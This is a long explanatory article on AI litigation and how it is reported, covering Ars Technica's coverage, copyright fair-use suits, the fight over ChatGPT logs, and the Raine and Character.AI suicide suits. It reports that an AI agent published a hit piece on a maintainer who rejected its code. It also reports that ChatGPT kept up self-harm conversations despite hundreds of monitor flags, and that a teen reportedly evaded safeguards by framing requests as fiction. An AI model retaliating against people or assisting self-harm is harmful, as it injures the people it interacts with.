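# Ashley Belanger's reporting on AI lawsuits and regulation

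## Who Ashley Belanger is and how lawsuits become news about AI

Ashley Belanger is a senior policy reporter at Ars Technica, a technology news site owned by Condé Nast. She covers copyright suits against artificial intelligence (AI) companies, suits over harm from chatbots, and state and federal AI lawmaking. This account is based on headlines, what others have written about her coverage, and the public record, not on the full text of her articles.

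Belanger was in the class of 2020 in MIT's graduate programme in science writing. Its alumni page, MIT's *Ashley Belanger*, lists her as senior technology reporter at Ars Technica. In 2020–21 she held a project fellowship from Knight Science Journalism. Her biography, Knight Science Journalism @MIT's *Ashley Belanger*, describes her as an investigative reporter interested in how science informs social policy. The National Geographic Society funded her reporting on conditions at Florida domestic violence centres during the pandemic. She also wrote about policy on child marriage, gun control, nursing homes and prisons for outlets including Teen Vogue, GBH News and The Boston Globe.

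In August 2024, Belanger's employer, Condé Nast, signed a multi-year content deal with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT and a frequent defendant in the AI lawsuits she covers. The terms are not public.

### From complaint to judgment

A civil suit begins when one party to a dispute files a complaint and pays a fee, according to *Civil Cases*, the U.S. federal judiciary's public guide. The party who files is the plaintiff, and the party who must respond is the defendant. The complaint contains allegations that have yet to be proved. In it, the plaintiff sets out the alleged facts, the laws at issue, the harm and the remedy wanted, according to a litigation fact sheet from the National Women's Law Center, an advocacy group.

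In July 2023 the comedian Sarah Silverman and two other authors filed a complaint against OpenAI. *Do Cases Generate Bad AI Law?*, by the law professor Alicia Solow-Niederman (2024), summarizes their allegation that the company took their books without permission and used them to train its language model. They sued as a class action, a suit that a few people bring on behalf of many with the same claim. A judge has to approve the class before they can represent it, so the class is only proposed when the suit is filed.

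On that day a reporter has little beyond the plaintiffs' version. It comes as a finished narrative from lawyers who know that journalists will read it, while the company usually offers a sentence or two through a spokesperson or declines to comment. Most US states also protect fair and accurate reports of court filings against defamation claims. An outlet can therefore publish a serious accusation within hours, without first checking whether it is true, as long as it attributes the accusation to the filing. As a result, a suit often gets its widest coverage before anyone has established whether its claims are true.

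The defendant can then respond in one of two ways, according to a public guide from the Nebraska Supreme Court. It can file an answer, in which it admits or denies each factual allegation and raises its defences, such as that the plaintiff sued too late. Or it can file a motion asking the court to rule against the plaintiff because some legal principle bars the claim. For an AI company sued by authors, the most important defence is fair use, the US rule that permits some copying without permission. The company gives its side in either filing, but a motion to dismiss is more useful to a reporter because the company's lawyers have to argue in it, whereas much of an answer may consist of numbered denials.

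Rulings on such motions are easy to misreport. At this stage, the judge generally assumes that the facts alleged in the complaint are true and decides only whether they would entitle the plaintiff to a legal remedy. A judge who lets a suit proceed has not found that the company did what the plaintiff alleges. U.S. Courts' list of grounds for dismissal includes failure to state a claim that the law recognises and lack of standing, which means that the plaintiff cannot show that they are connected to the matter and were harmed by it.

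*Doe v. GitHub*, for example, a suit that programmers brought over an AI coding assistant, changed so much at this stage that anyone who had read only about the original filing would have had the wrong idea of what the case was about. In May 2023 the judge dismissed the privacy claims for lack of standing because the plaintiffs had not identified the specific private information at issue, but let them try again. They filed a new complaint in June without the claim that GitHub had been negligent with their privacy. In January 2024, according to Solow-Niederman's notes on the case, the judge permanently dismissed more state-law claims, including negligence and unjust enrichment, while other parts of the suit survived.

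If a suit survives, it enters discovery, when each side must hand over evidence to the other. The parties send each other written questions, exchange documents and question witnesses under oath. This lets the plaintiff get information that only the company has, such as the OpenAI records that would confirm Silverman's claim that her book was in the training data. Reporters can't see most of this process, and a court order often keeps the material confidential.

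Evidence from discovery that becomes public does so piecemeal. The two sides often file motions over whether one of them is entitled to certain information, as they did over ChatGPT users' logs in The New York Times's suit against OpenAI, and they attach documents to later motions, sometimes with passages blacked out. An internal email made public this way is far better evidence than an allegation, but an opponent's lawyer chose it and decided which lines to quote. During discovery, whichever side filed last supplies the dominant account.

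Once discovery closes, either side may ask for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. According to a flow chart from the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas, the judge decides whether the parties still dispute any fact that matters. If they do not, the judge can decide the whole suit from the written filings, or decide some issues and leave the rest for trial. News stories now lead with the judge's account, which reporters can rely on most because the judge gives reasons and responds to both sides. The ruling has a narrower effect than headlines tend to suggest, because it binds the parties to that case but other trial judges do not have to follow it.

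Very few cases go to trial, the National Women's Law Center notes, and the parties may settle at any time. A settlement ends the dispute without a finding on who was right. In an ordinary suit the terms can stay secret, and each side then describes the outcome as it likes. A class settlement needs a judge's approval, so its terms normally reach the public file. A trial offers the most to a reporter who wants to know what happened, because the reporter can sit in open court and hear witnesses for both sides cross-examined. If there is a jury, it must ordinarily be unanimous. The court then enters a judgment, the formal record of the result.

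### Lawsuits as a form of regulation

Solow-Niederman gives the fullest explanation of why a policy reporter should spend so much time on private disputes. She argues that courts are already regulating AI, although people who write about AI governance tend to treat regulation by legislatures and liability in the courts as separate options, one coming before harm and the other after it. Lawsuits against AI companies are settling who may seek redress, where and when, and which injuries the law will recognize. She uses the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig's definition of regulation as the constraining effect of an action or policy, "whether intended by anyone or not," so a judge who only means to decide one dispute can still regulate an industry.

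She describes two ways in which this happens. First, judges make law as they decide cases. To resolve a dispute, a judge adopts a general principle, and later litigants invoke it. How much law results depends on how far later judges feel bound by the decision, and on whether the judge announced a firm rule or a loose standard. Second, lawsuits give companies an incentive to change. OpenAI has faced a negligence claim over personal data in its training material and a defamation claim over what ChatGPT produced about a named person. The threat of paying damages may lead a company to change its product whether or not it loses. This part of the argument comes from economic theory about tort law, the law of civil wrongs. Only the individual cases can show whether AI companies have in fact changed course under threat of suit.

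Most of the early suits against makers of generative AI rested on the Copyright Act of 1976. Solow-Niederman answers the objection that applying a statute is unlike making law by arguing that the Act leaves so much open that judges must fill it in. Fair use began as a judge-made doctrine, and when Congress put it into the statute, the accompanying House report said that there was "no disposition to freeze the doctrine." The statute's text doesn't settle whether training a language model is fair use, so judges must decide. Her answer is persuasive for copyright, the area in which the objection arises.

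She considers some of the consequences good. Lawsuits put issues such as artists' fear for their livelihoods on the public agenda. They can bring out information about systems that companies keep private, and they may be the only practical route when a legislature is deadlocked. These benefits all depend on somebody noticing. A discovery dispute, for example, does little for public debate if nobody reads about it, so reporters have a part in the process, which her argument implies but doesn't dwell on.

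She worries about the quality of the law these suits produce. The first case to arrive may have unusual facts, and a rule based on them will fit later cases badly. The decisions also rest with few people. By January 2024, just three judges, two in northern California and one in New York, were hearing nine of the copyright suits against OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta. The law may also fail to address the plaintiffs' real grievance. Writers who fear that AI will put them out of work have to sue over copying, because copyright law gives them no claim for losing a living. Courts have also tended to dismiss privacy claims unless the plaintiff can point to something concrete, as the GitHub programmers found.

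The main limit on litigation as regulation is money, because suits reach only the harms that someone can afford to litigate. The large costs are lawyers, expert witnesses and years of discovery against a well-funded company. The filing fee is small, and a court can waive it for a plaintiff who cannot pay. Solow-Niederman studied the fourteen private suits over generative AI that were filed by 1 October 2023 and pending in American courts. One of her concerns is that the people pressing claims come mostly from lucrative sectors, such as established authors and artists.

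Later cases weaken that point but don't eliminate it. Lawyers in injury cases often work for a share of the damages, which allows a family of ordinary means to sue, as the parents of a teenager who died by suicide did in *Raine v. OpenAI*. But these lawyers still have to pick cases that could bring a large award. Class actions can pool many small losses, but only if each member has suffered a harm that a court will recognise. People don't file complaints over harms that are diffuse or that they never discover. Solow-Niederman suggests that more litigation, from a wider range of people, may be the remedy for bad AI law from the courts, an idea she calls counterintuitive.

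A news beat that follows the court docket takes on the same bias. It covers authors, newspapers and bereaved families because they sued, and leaves out people like the renter who was turned down for a flat by an automated system and never learned why.

### Framing, headlines and a retraction

Framing is the choice of which actor, fact or conflict a story puts first. A story about the Silverman complaint could have been headlined "Authors accuse OpenAI of taking their books" or "OpenAI faces test of how AI may learn." Both of these invented headlines are accurate, but the first is about a wrong and the people who suffered it, while the second is about a technology and an open legal question. People who read only the headline will come away with different ideas of what is at stake.

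A headline shows whom the outlet presented as the actor, whether it marked an allegation as an allegation, and which of several events in a case it chose to cover. Many headlines together can reveal a pattern, such as a habit of leading with plaintiffs. But a headline doesn't show how the article weighs the company's reply, what context it supplies, or whether it is right. It also isn't safe evidence of the reporter's own view, because editors write the headlines at many publications.

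Ars Technica published an example in February 2026, in a story that Belanger did not write. Its headline stated that "an AI agent published a hit piece on someone by name." An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks on its own. The target was Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain a widely used programming library and who had rejected the agent's code. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* pointed out that the available information did not show whether the agent had acted by itself or a person was posing as one. The headline had therefore presented an open question as fact, which any reader could have noticed. Readers could not have told from the headline that the story also had a worse fault, which was that it attributed to Shambaugh's blog several quotations he had never written.

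The site pulled the story on 13 February, the day it appeared, and Fisher, the editor-in-chief, apologised in a note two days later. Benj Edwards, the senior AI reporter, and Kyle Orland, who covers games, had written it. Edwards took full responsibility and said that Orland had played no part in the error. TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* (2026) relays his account that he was ill with a fever and was using an experimental AI tool to pull verbatim passages from the blog. He said that when the tool refused, he pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why, got a paraphrase, and did not check it against the original. Ars Technica then dismissed him, which Maggie Harrison Dupré first reported in *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes*. Fisher said that a review of recent work had found no other cases.

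Ars Technica already barred AI-generated material unless the site clearly labelled it and presented it for demonstration. A writer at OSNews, another technology site, objected that the rule as Fisher stated it did not cover using AI for research or for summarising sources, which is where this error arose. The objection is a good one, since Edwards maintained that he and Orland had written the article themselves. On 27 February Ars Technica's creative director promised readers a guide to how the newsroom does and does not use AI. The site had posted a page headed "Our newsroom AI policy" by 23 April, when a forum user, zdw (2026), shared the link in *Our newsroom AI policy*. Bauder (2026), in *More complex by the day*, cites an estimate that less than half of US outlets have developed and published a policy on AI.

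## Copyright suits: fair use, pirated books and chat logs as evidence

Section 107 of the Copyright Act gives judges four factors to weigh when a company pleads fair use:

1. The purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial. Judges ask here whether the use is transformative, meaning that it gives the material a new purpose or character.
2. The nature of the copyrighted work. A novel gets stronger protection than a factual report.
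3. How much of the work the defendant took, and how important that part was.
4. The effect on the market for the work, or on its value.

No single fair use factor decides a case. OpenAI relies mainly on the first and fourth factors. Its public page on its defence, *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, argues that training is transformative and does not harm the market for the originals.

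An AI company may use the same book in several ways, and each use needs its own defence. The company first has to get a copy, then copies the text again to train a model, adjusting the model's internal numbers until it predicts the text well. The model may later reproduce passages for users. A headline about a ruling on "AI training" may therefore cover only part of a case.

### Bartz v. Anthropic

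In August 2024 the authors Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Court documents showed that the company had downloaded more than seven million books from pirate sites, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*. Anthropic had also bought and scanned millions more. The authors did not claim that Claude reproduced their books for users, so Judge William Alsup had to rule only on how Anthropic had acquired the books and trained on them.

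In June 2025 Alsup held that training on lawfully acquired books was "quintessentially transformative" and fair use, but that downloading and keeping pirated copies was not. Two days later, in a case with similar facts, *Kadrey v. Meta*, another judge in the same district instead treated Meta's downloads from a pirate library as a necessary part of training its models, which he found to be fair use. Alsup's approach is more convincing when a company keeps the files, because a permanent library has uses beyond training. OpenAI cites both rulings on its page as proof that training is fair use but does not mention that Anthropic lost on the pirated copies.

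That loss exposed Anthropic to much larger damages when Alsup certified a class that summer. The class covered everyone who owned the reproduction rights to a book in two pirated collections, if the book had a standard identification number and a US copyright registration, for a total of 482,460 works. US law lets the owner of a registered work claim damages without proving any loss, normally $750 to $30,000 per work and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. Anthropic therefore faced between $362 million and $72 billion in damages, with a trial due in December 2025. In August it agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about four times the minimum and 2 per cent of the maximum.

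In a social media post promoting its coverage on 27 August, Ars Technica relayed a warning from "AI advocates" that claims from every author in the class would "financially ruin" the entire industry. NISO's *Anthropic Moves to Settle Authors' Class Action Lawsuit* (2025) reproduces the post. Ars Technica properly attributed the warning, but the prediction depended on damages far above what Anthropic had just agreed to pay, and the class covered one company's use of two collections.

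Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave the settlement final approval on 20 July 2026, according to *Copyright Claimholders’ Class Action Against Anthropic*, a page by Lieff Cabraser, one of the two law firms that led the case. The firm puts the payment at about $3,000 per work, which is close to the whole fund divided by the number of works, before deductions. In late 2025 the lawyers were seeking up to a quarter of the fund, which would reduce the average to about $2,300, although unclaimed shares could raise it again. Authors and publishers split the money equally by default.

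Anthropic must also destroy the pirated files. In return, the class gave up its claims over the listed books, but only for what Anthropic did before 25 August 2025. The deal gives the company no licence for future training and leaves authors free to sue over outputs. It also ended the case before an appeals court could review Alsup's reasoning, so his view of training is still only one trial judge's. The settlement paid authors only for the piracy, and plaintiffs' lawyers have responded by focusing on it. Wolters Kluwer notes that most new suits over books now allege downloads from pirate libraries.

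### Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence

The first US appeals court to decide whether AI training can be fair use ruled against the AI company, as Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* reported. The company, a start-up called Ross Intelligence, had built a search engine for lawyers, a much simpler technology than a chatbot, to compete with Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in a judicial opinion, and link each one to the relevant passage.

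Ross needed examples of legal questions matched with good and bad answers. A contractor wrote about 25,000 memos for it, each with one question and four to six passages from opinions, graded from "great" to "irrelevant." The drafters used thousands of headnotes to frame the questions, and the "great" answer was most often the passage that Westlaw had linked to the headnote. Ross trained its program on the memos. The trial judge found that Ross had infringed copyright in 2,243 headnotes.

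On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, upheld that ruling. *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), written for the panel, described the dispute as "no more than an ordinary copyright case." The headnotes were creative enough for copyright, and Ross had used them for a very similar purpose while aiming to compete directly. Ross advertised against Westlaw at similar prices, and some law firms switched.

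The judge also explained that Ross's AI was not generative because it created no new expression. It answered lawyers' questions with passages from a bank of about ten million judicial opinions, which are not under copyright. Unlike Ross, OpenAI can argue that its models write new text and so serve a new purpose. Before the ruling, Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal’s Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, listed two more differences: headnotes are less creative than most of the works in the larger suits, and Ross competed more directly with its source.

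Even so, the ruling is unfavorable for chatbot makers. Ross lost even though its product never showed users a headnote, so a company can infringe by training alone. The argument about competition could also apply to a chatbot that answers questions about the news. Madigan (2026), writing for a group that represents copyright owners, also sees the ruling as a threat to AI companies in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) contends that the panel misapplied merger, the doctrine that copyright does not protect words when there are very few ways to express an idea. Trial judges in New York and California, where most of the large suits are, do not have to follow the Third Circuit.

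### The fight over ChatGPT logs

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and other publishers brought similar suits. In April 2025, a dozen cases went to Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). The publishers say that ChatGPT can reproduce their articles word for word. OpenAI replies that the Times manipulated prompts to force such results. The best evidence of what happens in ordinary use is OpenAI's logs of what users typed and what ChatGPT answered.

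OpenAI was deleting some of the chat logs. When the publishers complained in January 2025, Ona Wang, the magistrate judge in charge of discovery, refused to order the company to keep everything. She asked instead whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete. By May OpenAI had not told her whether it would do so without an order. On 13 May, Wang (2025) ordered it in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* to preserve all output logs it would otherwise delete, even where a user had requested deletion or a privacy law required it.

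The order covered ordinary ChatGPT accounts and many software developers who paid for access to the models, but exempted the Enterprise and Edu versions. In *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats*, a post on his widely read blog, the programmer Willison called the order "very worrying" and thought that paying customers might leave for rivals. OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended on 9 October 2025. Willison (2025) reports in *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data* that the company still had to keep the logs it had already saved and data from accounts that the Times had flagged.

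By then the two sides were arguing over how much the publishers could see. The publishers had proposed a sample of 1.4 billion conversations, then asked the court for 120 million, and finally accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. In October they asked for the entire sample. OpenAI offered to search it and hand over only the conversations related to their articles. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) describes this offer as a change of position. In its brief to Stein, OpenAI (2025) insisted that the parties had never agreed on what it would hand over. On 7 November Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million conversations after removing identifying details. She later refused to reconsider, and Stein upheld her order on 5 January 2026.

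The publishers had several reasons for wanting conversations that did not quote them. Their experts planned to measure how often people ask ChatGPT about news, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* (2025), and that bears on whether it takes readers away from newspapers. The publishers could also use the full sample to test OpenAI's charge that the Times had manipulated its evidence. If OpenAI ran the searches, they could not check what it had missed. Wang and Stein accepted that even unrelated logs could matter to the fair use defence.

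OpenAI argued that the order was disproportionate. The publishers had estimated that only 0.001 to 0.006 per cent of conversations would be relevant, or 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million in the sample. The rest came from people with no part in the lawsuit, who might have been drafting a love letter or asking about their immigration status. OpenAI said that no court would make Google hand over millions of irrelevant Gmail messages. It relied on an earlier case in which an appeals court protected wiretapped conversations. Stein found the wiretap comparison weak, because ChatGPT's users had given their words to OpenAI voluntarily and nobody disputed that OpenAI could lawfully keep them.

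The judges had the better argument about the sample. A court order let only the publishers' lawyers and experts see the logs and barred them from disclosing the contents. Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory University, told Bloomberg Law that OpenAI's response was reasonable as public relations but not as law. The privacy objection to the May order was much stronger, because for five months that order overrode the choices of people who thought they had deleted their chats.

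In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs, from before it installed a filter to stop its models repeating protected text, as Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported. In July the publishers asked for sanctions. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reported that they accused the company of deleting logs and of concealing for two years that it had tools to search for their work.

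### How the headlines framed it

Ars Technica headlined its report on Stein's January 2026 ruling "News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs," presenting the dispute as a contest between companies that the publishers won. OpenAI had published its own account, *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy*, on 12 November 2025. That title casts the Times as an intruder and OpenAI as the defender of its users.

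Of the two headlines, Ars Technica's is more accurate. The publishers had won, and "news orgs" reflects that the Times was one of several plaintiffs. OpenAI's title states as fact the disputed conclusion that this was an invasion of privacy. It also leaves out the judge, although Wang had issued her order five days earlier. But the Ars Technica headline leaves out the users, whom OpenAI put first. A reader could not tell from it that the logs were other people's conversations, or that OpenAI had to remove identifying details.

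The ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* was more neutral and attributed the obligation to the judge. An earlier Futurism story, Al-Sibai's *Judge Rules That Newspaper Is Allowed to Search Through Users’ ChatGPT Logs*, overstated the threat to users. It credited Ars Technica's reporting and told readers that the Times would soon have access to "all of OpenAI's user archives." The publishers actually got a sample, which Tobitt (2025), in *OpenAI ordered to share 20 million ChatGPT user logs with news publishers*, put at less than 0.05 per cent of the total.

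Ars Technica had reasons to favor either side, since it belongs to the same industry as the plaintiffs and its owner has a deal with OpenAI. One headline is not enough to show that either connection affected its coverage.

### The fair use motions

In September 2026 the parties asked Stein to rule on fair use without a trial. Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case* reported that the federal government sided with OpenAI and Microsoft, telling Stein that training should not expose developers to broad liability. On 6 November Stein accepted 56 briefs from outsiders. Hendrix reported five days later that the motions were still undecided.

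The logs ended up helping OpenAI. Its expert found 24 cases of verbatim copying in the 20 million conversations, or about one in 830,000, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026), a summary from a site that tracks these cases. That rate is meaningful only because the sample includes the unrelated conversations OpenAI had fought to withhold, which supports the judges' view that they were relevant. The count comes from one side's expert, and even at that rate, every ten billion conversations would contain about 12,000 cases of copying. OpenAI keeps tens of billions of conversations.

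A low rate of copying in outputs does not settle whether the training was lawful. The publishers argue that OpenAI copied whole articles to deliver news, the same purpose the articles already served, and that the companies' own experts admit the models could have worked without them. PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026) also covers their challenge to retrieval, in which a chatbot looks up current articles to answer a question. Retrieval is harder to defend than training because the answer may replace a visit to the newspaper's site. The publishers' weak point is that copyright does not protect facts. In *News Orgs Need To Show AI Uses More Than Just Facts*, experts told Law360 that the publishers must show that chatbots use their prose, or that AI output is diluting the market for human journalism.

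The parties also disagree about whether publishers gave permission by leaving their sites open. OpenAI says it used data from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web whose crawler follows robots.txt, a file that lists pages bots should not visit. The publishers answer that copyright does not require them to opt out. Opting out may not work anyway. *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (Kim, Bock and colleagues, 2025) tracked 130 bots across 36 websites for 40 days and found that they complied less as the rules became stricter, and that AI search crawlers rarely checked the file at all. All the sites belonged to one institution, so the rates may differ elsewhere. Some site owners have turned to traps, which Ars Technica covered in January 2025. 404 Media's *Developer Creates Infinite Maze That Traps AI Training Bots* had already described one called Nepenthes, which feeds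 crawlers slow-loading pages that link only to more such pages. Its pseudonymous creator said bots had hit the pages millions of times, though someone claiming to run an AI company said such traps were easy to avoid.

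## Chatbot harm suits: defective design, warnings and misuse

Product liability is a maker's legal responsibility for harm from a defective product or a missing warning. Since 2024, families of people who died after long conversations with chatbots have brought product liability claims against AI companies. A plaintiff has to show that the company owed the user a duty of care, that the product was defective or lacked a warning, that this helped cause the harm, and that damages can compensate for the harm.

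The same facts can support both a negligence claim and a strict liability claim. Negligence requires the plaintiff to prove that the company was careless, while strict liability requires proof only that the product was defective and that the defect caused harm. Strict liability generally covers products but not services, so the two sides in these cases argue at length about whether a chatbot is a product or a service.

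### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on 26 August 2025. Their 16-year-old son, Adam, had died by suicide that April after months of conversations with ChatGPT. In their *First Amended Complaint*, the Raines bring both negligence and strict liability claims over the lack of warnings and the design of GPT-4o, the model Adam used.

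California has two tests for a defective design, and the Raines say that GPT-4o fails both. A product fails the first if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in a foreseeable use. The Raines argue that nobody expects a chatbot to become a child's confidant and then help him harm himself. A product fails the second if the risks of its design outweigh the benefits. Evidence that a safer design was possible helps show this, and the Raines point out that ChatGPT flatly refused requests for copyrighted material, so OpenAI knew how to build such refusals.

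A company must also warn of dangers it knew or could have known about at the time. The Raines say that a warning about emotional dependency and the limits of the safeguards would have let them supervise or stop Adam's use. They allege that the design and the missing warnings were each a "substantial factor" in his death. They want damages, including punitive damages, and a court order requiring safeguards for minors.

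The Raines' main evidence of a design choice is a change in OpenAI's written rules. Under the 2022 guidelines, ChatGPT had to refuse requests for several kinds of content, including self-harm. On 8 May 2024, five days before GPT-4o came out, OpenAI replaced those guidelines with the Model Spec, its rules for how its models should behave. ChatGPT was now supposed to let distressed users feel heard and not "change or quit the conversation." In February 2025, OpenAI moved self-harm from its list of disallowed content to a heading about taking extra care. The Raines allege that Adam went from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 by April.

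The Raines overstate the first of these changes when they describe the 2022 rule as a ban on any discussion of suicide. The passage they reproduce covers only "content that promotes, encourages, or depicts acts of self-harm." Under the 2024 rules, ChatGPT was also supposed to encourage people to seek support and offer crisis resources, and the 2025 version still barred it from encouraging or enabling self-harm. The instruction to stay in the conversation is harder to defend, because the passages the Raines quote make no exception for a user whose condition is plainly getting worse. OpenAI could reply that cutting off a suicidal person is dangerous too. In September 2025, a group of clinicians proposed a middle course. ChatGPT would immediately say that it is not human and cannot give the support the person needs, then refer them to someone they trust or to the 988 crisis line.

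The Raines also rely on OpenAI's monitoring software, which flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90 per cent confidence. According to the Raines, nothing ended the chats or alerted his parents. The flags are strong evidence that OpenAI could have detected the danger. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reported their allegation that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, while Adam mentioned it more than 200 times. This is weaker evidence because the count does not separate harmful replies from referrals to a suicide hotline.

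The Raines allege that Altman brought the launch of GPT-4o forward over the objections of safety staff and cut months of testing. They draw support from a document that OpenAI published with a later model, GPT-5, in August 2025. It shows that GPT-4o had a perfect score on self-harm instructions in single-question tests but scored only 73.5 per cent in conversations with several turns. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged in a blog post that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions." The test scores and this acknowledgement are the Raines' best facts because they come from OpenAI. They do not establish when the company learned of the weakness, which matters for the warning claims and for punitive damages, but discovery could.

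### OpenAI's reply

In its answer, filed on 25 November 2025, OpenAI called Adam's death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it. According to Insurance Journal (2025), OpenAI said that Adam had told the chatbot he had recurring suicidal thoughts in the years before he used it, and that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. OpenAI also said that he got round its safeguards by giving harmless reasons for his questions, such as creating a character, and that he found information elsewhere, including on another AI platform.

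Both sides seem to agree about Adam's earlier risk of suicide. In their complaint, the Raines quote Adam telling ChatGPT that he had been suicidal since he was about eleven. But that does not defeat their claim, since a substantial factor need not be the only cause, and a product can make an existing condition worse. Both sides can use the referrals, which show that some safeguards worked, but also that ChatGPT responded to signs of danger more than 100 times and then continued the conversation. The Raines add that it often gave no warning, even in a first exchange.

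OpenAI also attributes the harm to Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT," in a passage that Futurism quotes. Lawler's *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites terms of use violations* reports that the company's terms bar teenagers from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent, and bar everyone from bypassing its protections or using it for self-harm.

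Misuse is weak as a complete defence. A maker has to design for foreseeable use, including use that breaks its rules, and OpenAI had written instructions for how ChatGPT should treat people who talk about suicide, so it can hardly call such conversations unforeseeable. OpenAI has a better argument if the chat logs show that the user deliberately evaded the safeguards. Misuse could also reduce what OpenAI has to pay, because California juries can divide responsibility between a maker and a user.

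No court has yet ruled on misuse or on other causes in *Raine*. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), an article on a University of Minnesota law journal site, predicts that causation will be the deciding issue in negligence and wrongful death claims against chatbot makers, and that the outcomes will depend heavily on the facts of each case. If so, a jury would normally decide these claims after hearing expert testimony on how a chatbot can affect someone already at risk.

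### Three headlines about one filing

Ars Technica headlined its story on OpenAI's answer "OpenAI says dead teen violated TOS [terms of service] when he used ChatGPT to plan suicide." Bloomberg's headline was *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), and the Guardian's was "ChatGPT firm blames boy's suicide on 'misuse' of its technology."

Bloomberg led with OpenAI's denial of causation and added the 100 referrals in its opening sentence. Ars Technica led with the breach of the terms. The Guardian used the broader legal category of "misuse", with quotation marks to show that the word was OpenAI's. The Ars Technica and Guardian headlines mentioned neither the earlier risk factors nor the referrals, while Bloomberg's headline left out that OpenAI had faulted the boy's conduct.

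OpenAI pleads misuse as a fallback in its filing. The passage on misuse begins "To the extent that any 'cause' can be attributed to this tragic event," so the argument matters only if OpenAI's main denial fails. Defendants routinely plead such alternatives, partly because they may lose the right to raise a defence they leave out. Bloomberg's headline therefore best reflects OpenAI's case as a whole, though it is also the headline OpenAI would probably have preferred.

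The Ars Technica headline is accurate and attributes the argument to OpenAI. It also makes the company sound callous by setting a breach of website rules beside a child's death, and someone who read only the headline might think this was OpenAI's whole defence. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's 'misuse' of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide* also led with the terms of use, and its writer agreed with the family's lawyer that the response was "disturbing." None of the headlines mentioned the Raines' central allegation, that OpenAI had loosened its rules on self-harm before Adam died.

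### The Character.AI suits

The most important ruling so far on whether product liability covers chatbots came in an earlier case, Megan Garcia's suit against Character.AI, which lets users talk to chatbots that play characters. Garcia sued the company, its two founders and Google in a federal court in Florida in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. Her lawyers called it the first wrongful death suit against an AI company. Within about a year they had taken on five more families with claims against Character.AI.

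Character.AI asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case. In a passage of its brief reproduced in slides from George Mason University (2026), the company compared the case to dismissed suits over music, films and video games. It argued that the First Amendment barred the claims, that product liability does not apply to services or ideas, and that Garcia had not identified any legal duty.

In May 2025 Conway allowed most of the suit to go ahead. As McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) explain, she treated the app as a product because Garcia alleged harm from defects in its design. Her reasoning does not cover harm from the ideas a chatbot expresses. According to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), she held that Character.AI could assert its users' right to receive speech, but she was not prepared to hold that a chatbot's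 output is protected speech. That left the defence open for later in the case. She also kept Google and the founders in the suit. Garcia's lawyers at the Tech Justice Law Project thought the decision on the founders was especially notable for future cases.

Conway's distinction between design and ideas is easy to apply to a missing age check but much harder to apply to a chatbot's replies, because producing text is what the product does. National Law Review raises a related difficulty. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written that developers do not know precisely why a model chooses its words, so a plaintiff may struggle to trace a harmful reply to a particular design decision. The Raines partly avoid this problem by relying on features that OpenAI chose deliberately, such as ChatGPT's memory and its written rules on self-harm.

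Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. As with Anthropic's settlement with authors, the deal came before an appeals court could review Conway's ruling. Judges in California may find its reasoning persuasive but do not have to follow it.

Her ruling also left Section 230 untested. This US law shields online services from liability for content that others supply, and social media companies have often used it successfully against suits over their users' posts. Character.AI did not rely on it in its motion to dismiss, but OpenAI has pleaded it in *Raine*, according to Lawler. The law is a poor fit for ChatGPT, which composes its own replies. To use this defence, OpenAI would have to present those replies as other people's content, which would be hard to reconcile with any argument in the copyright suits that its models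 write something new.

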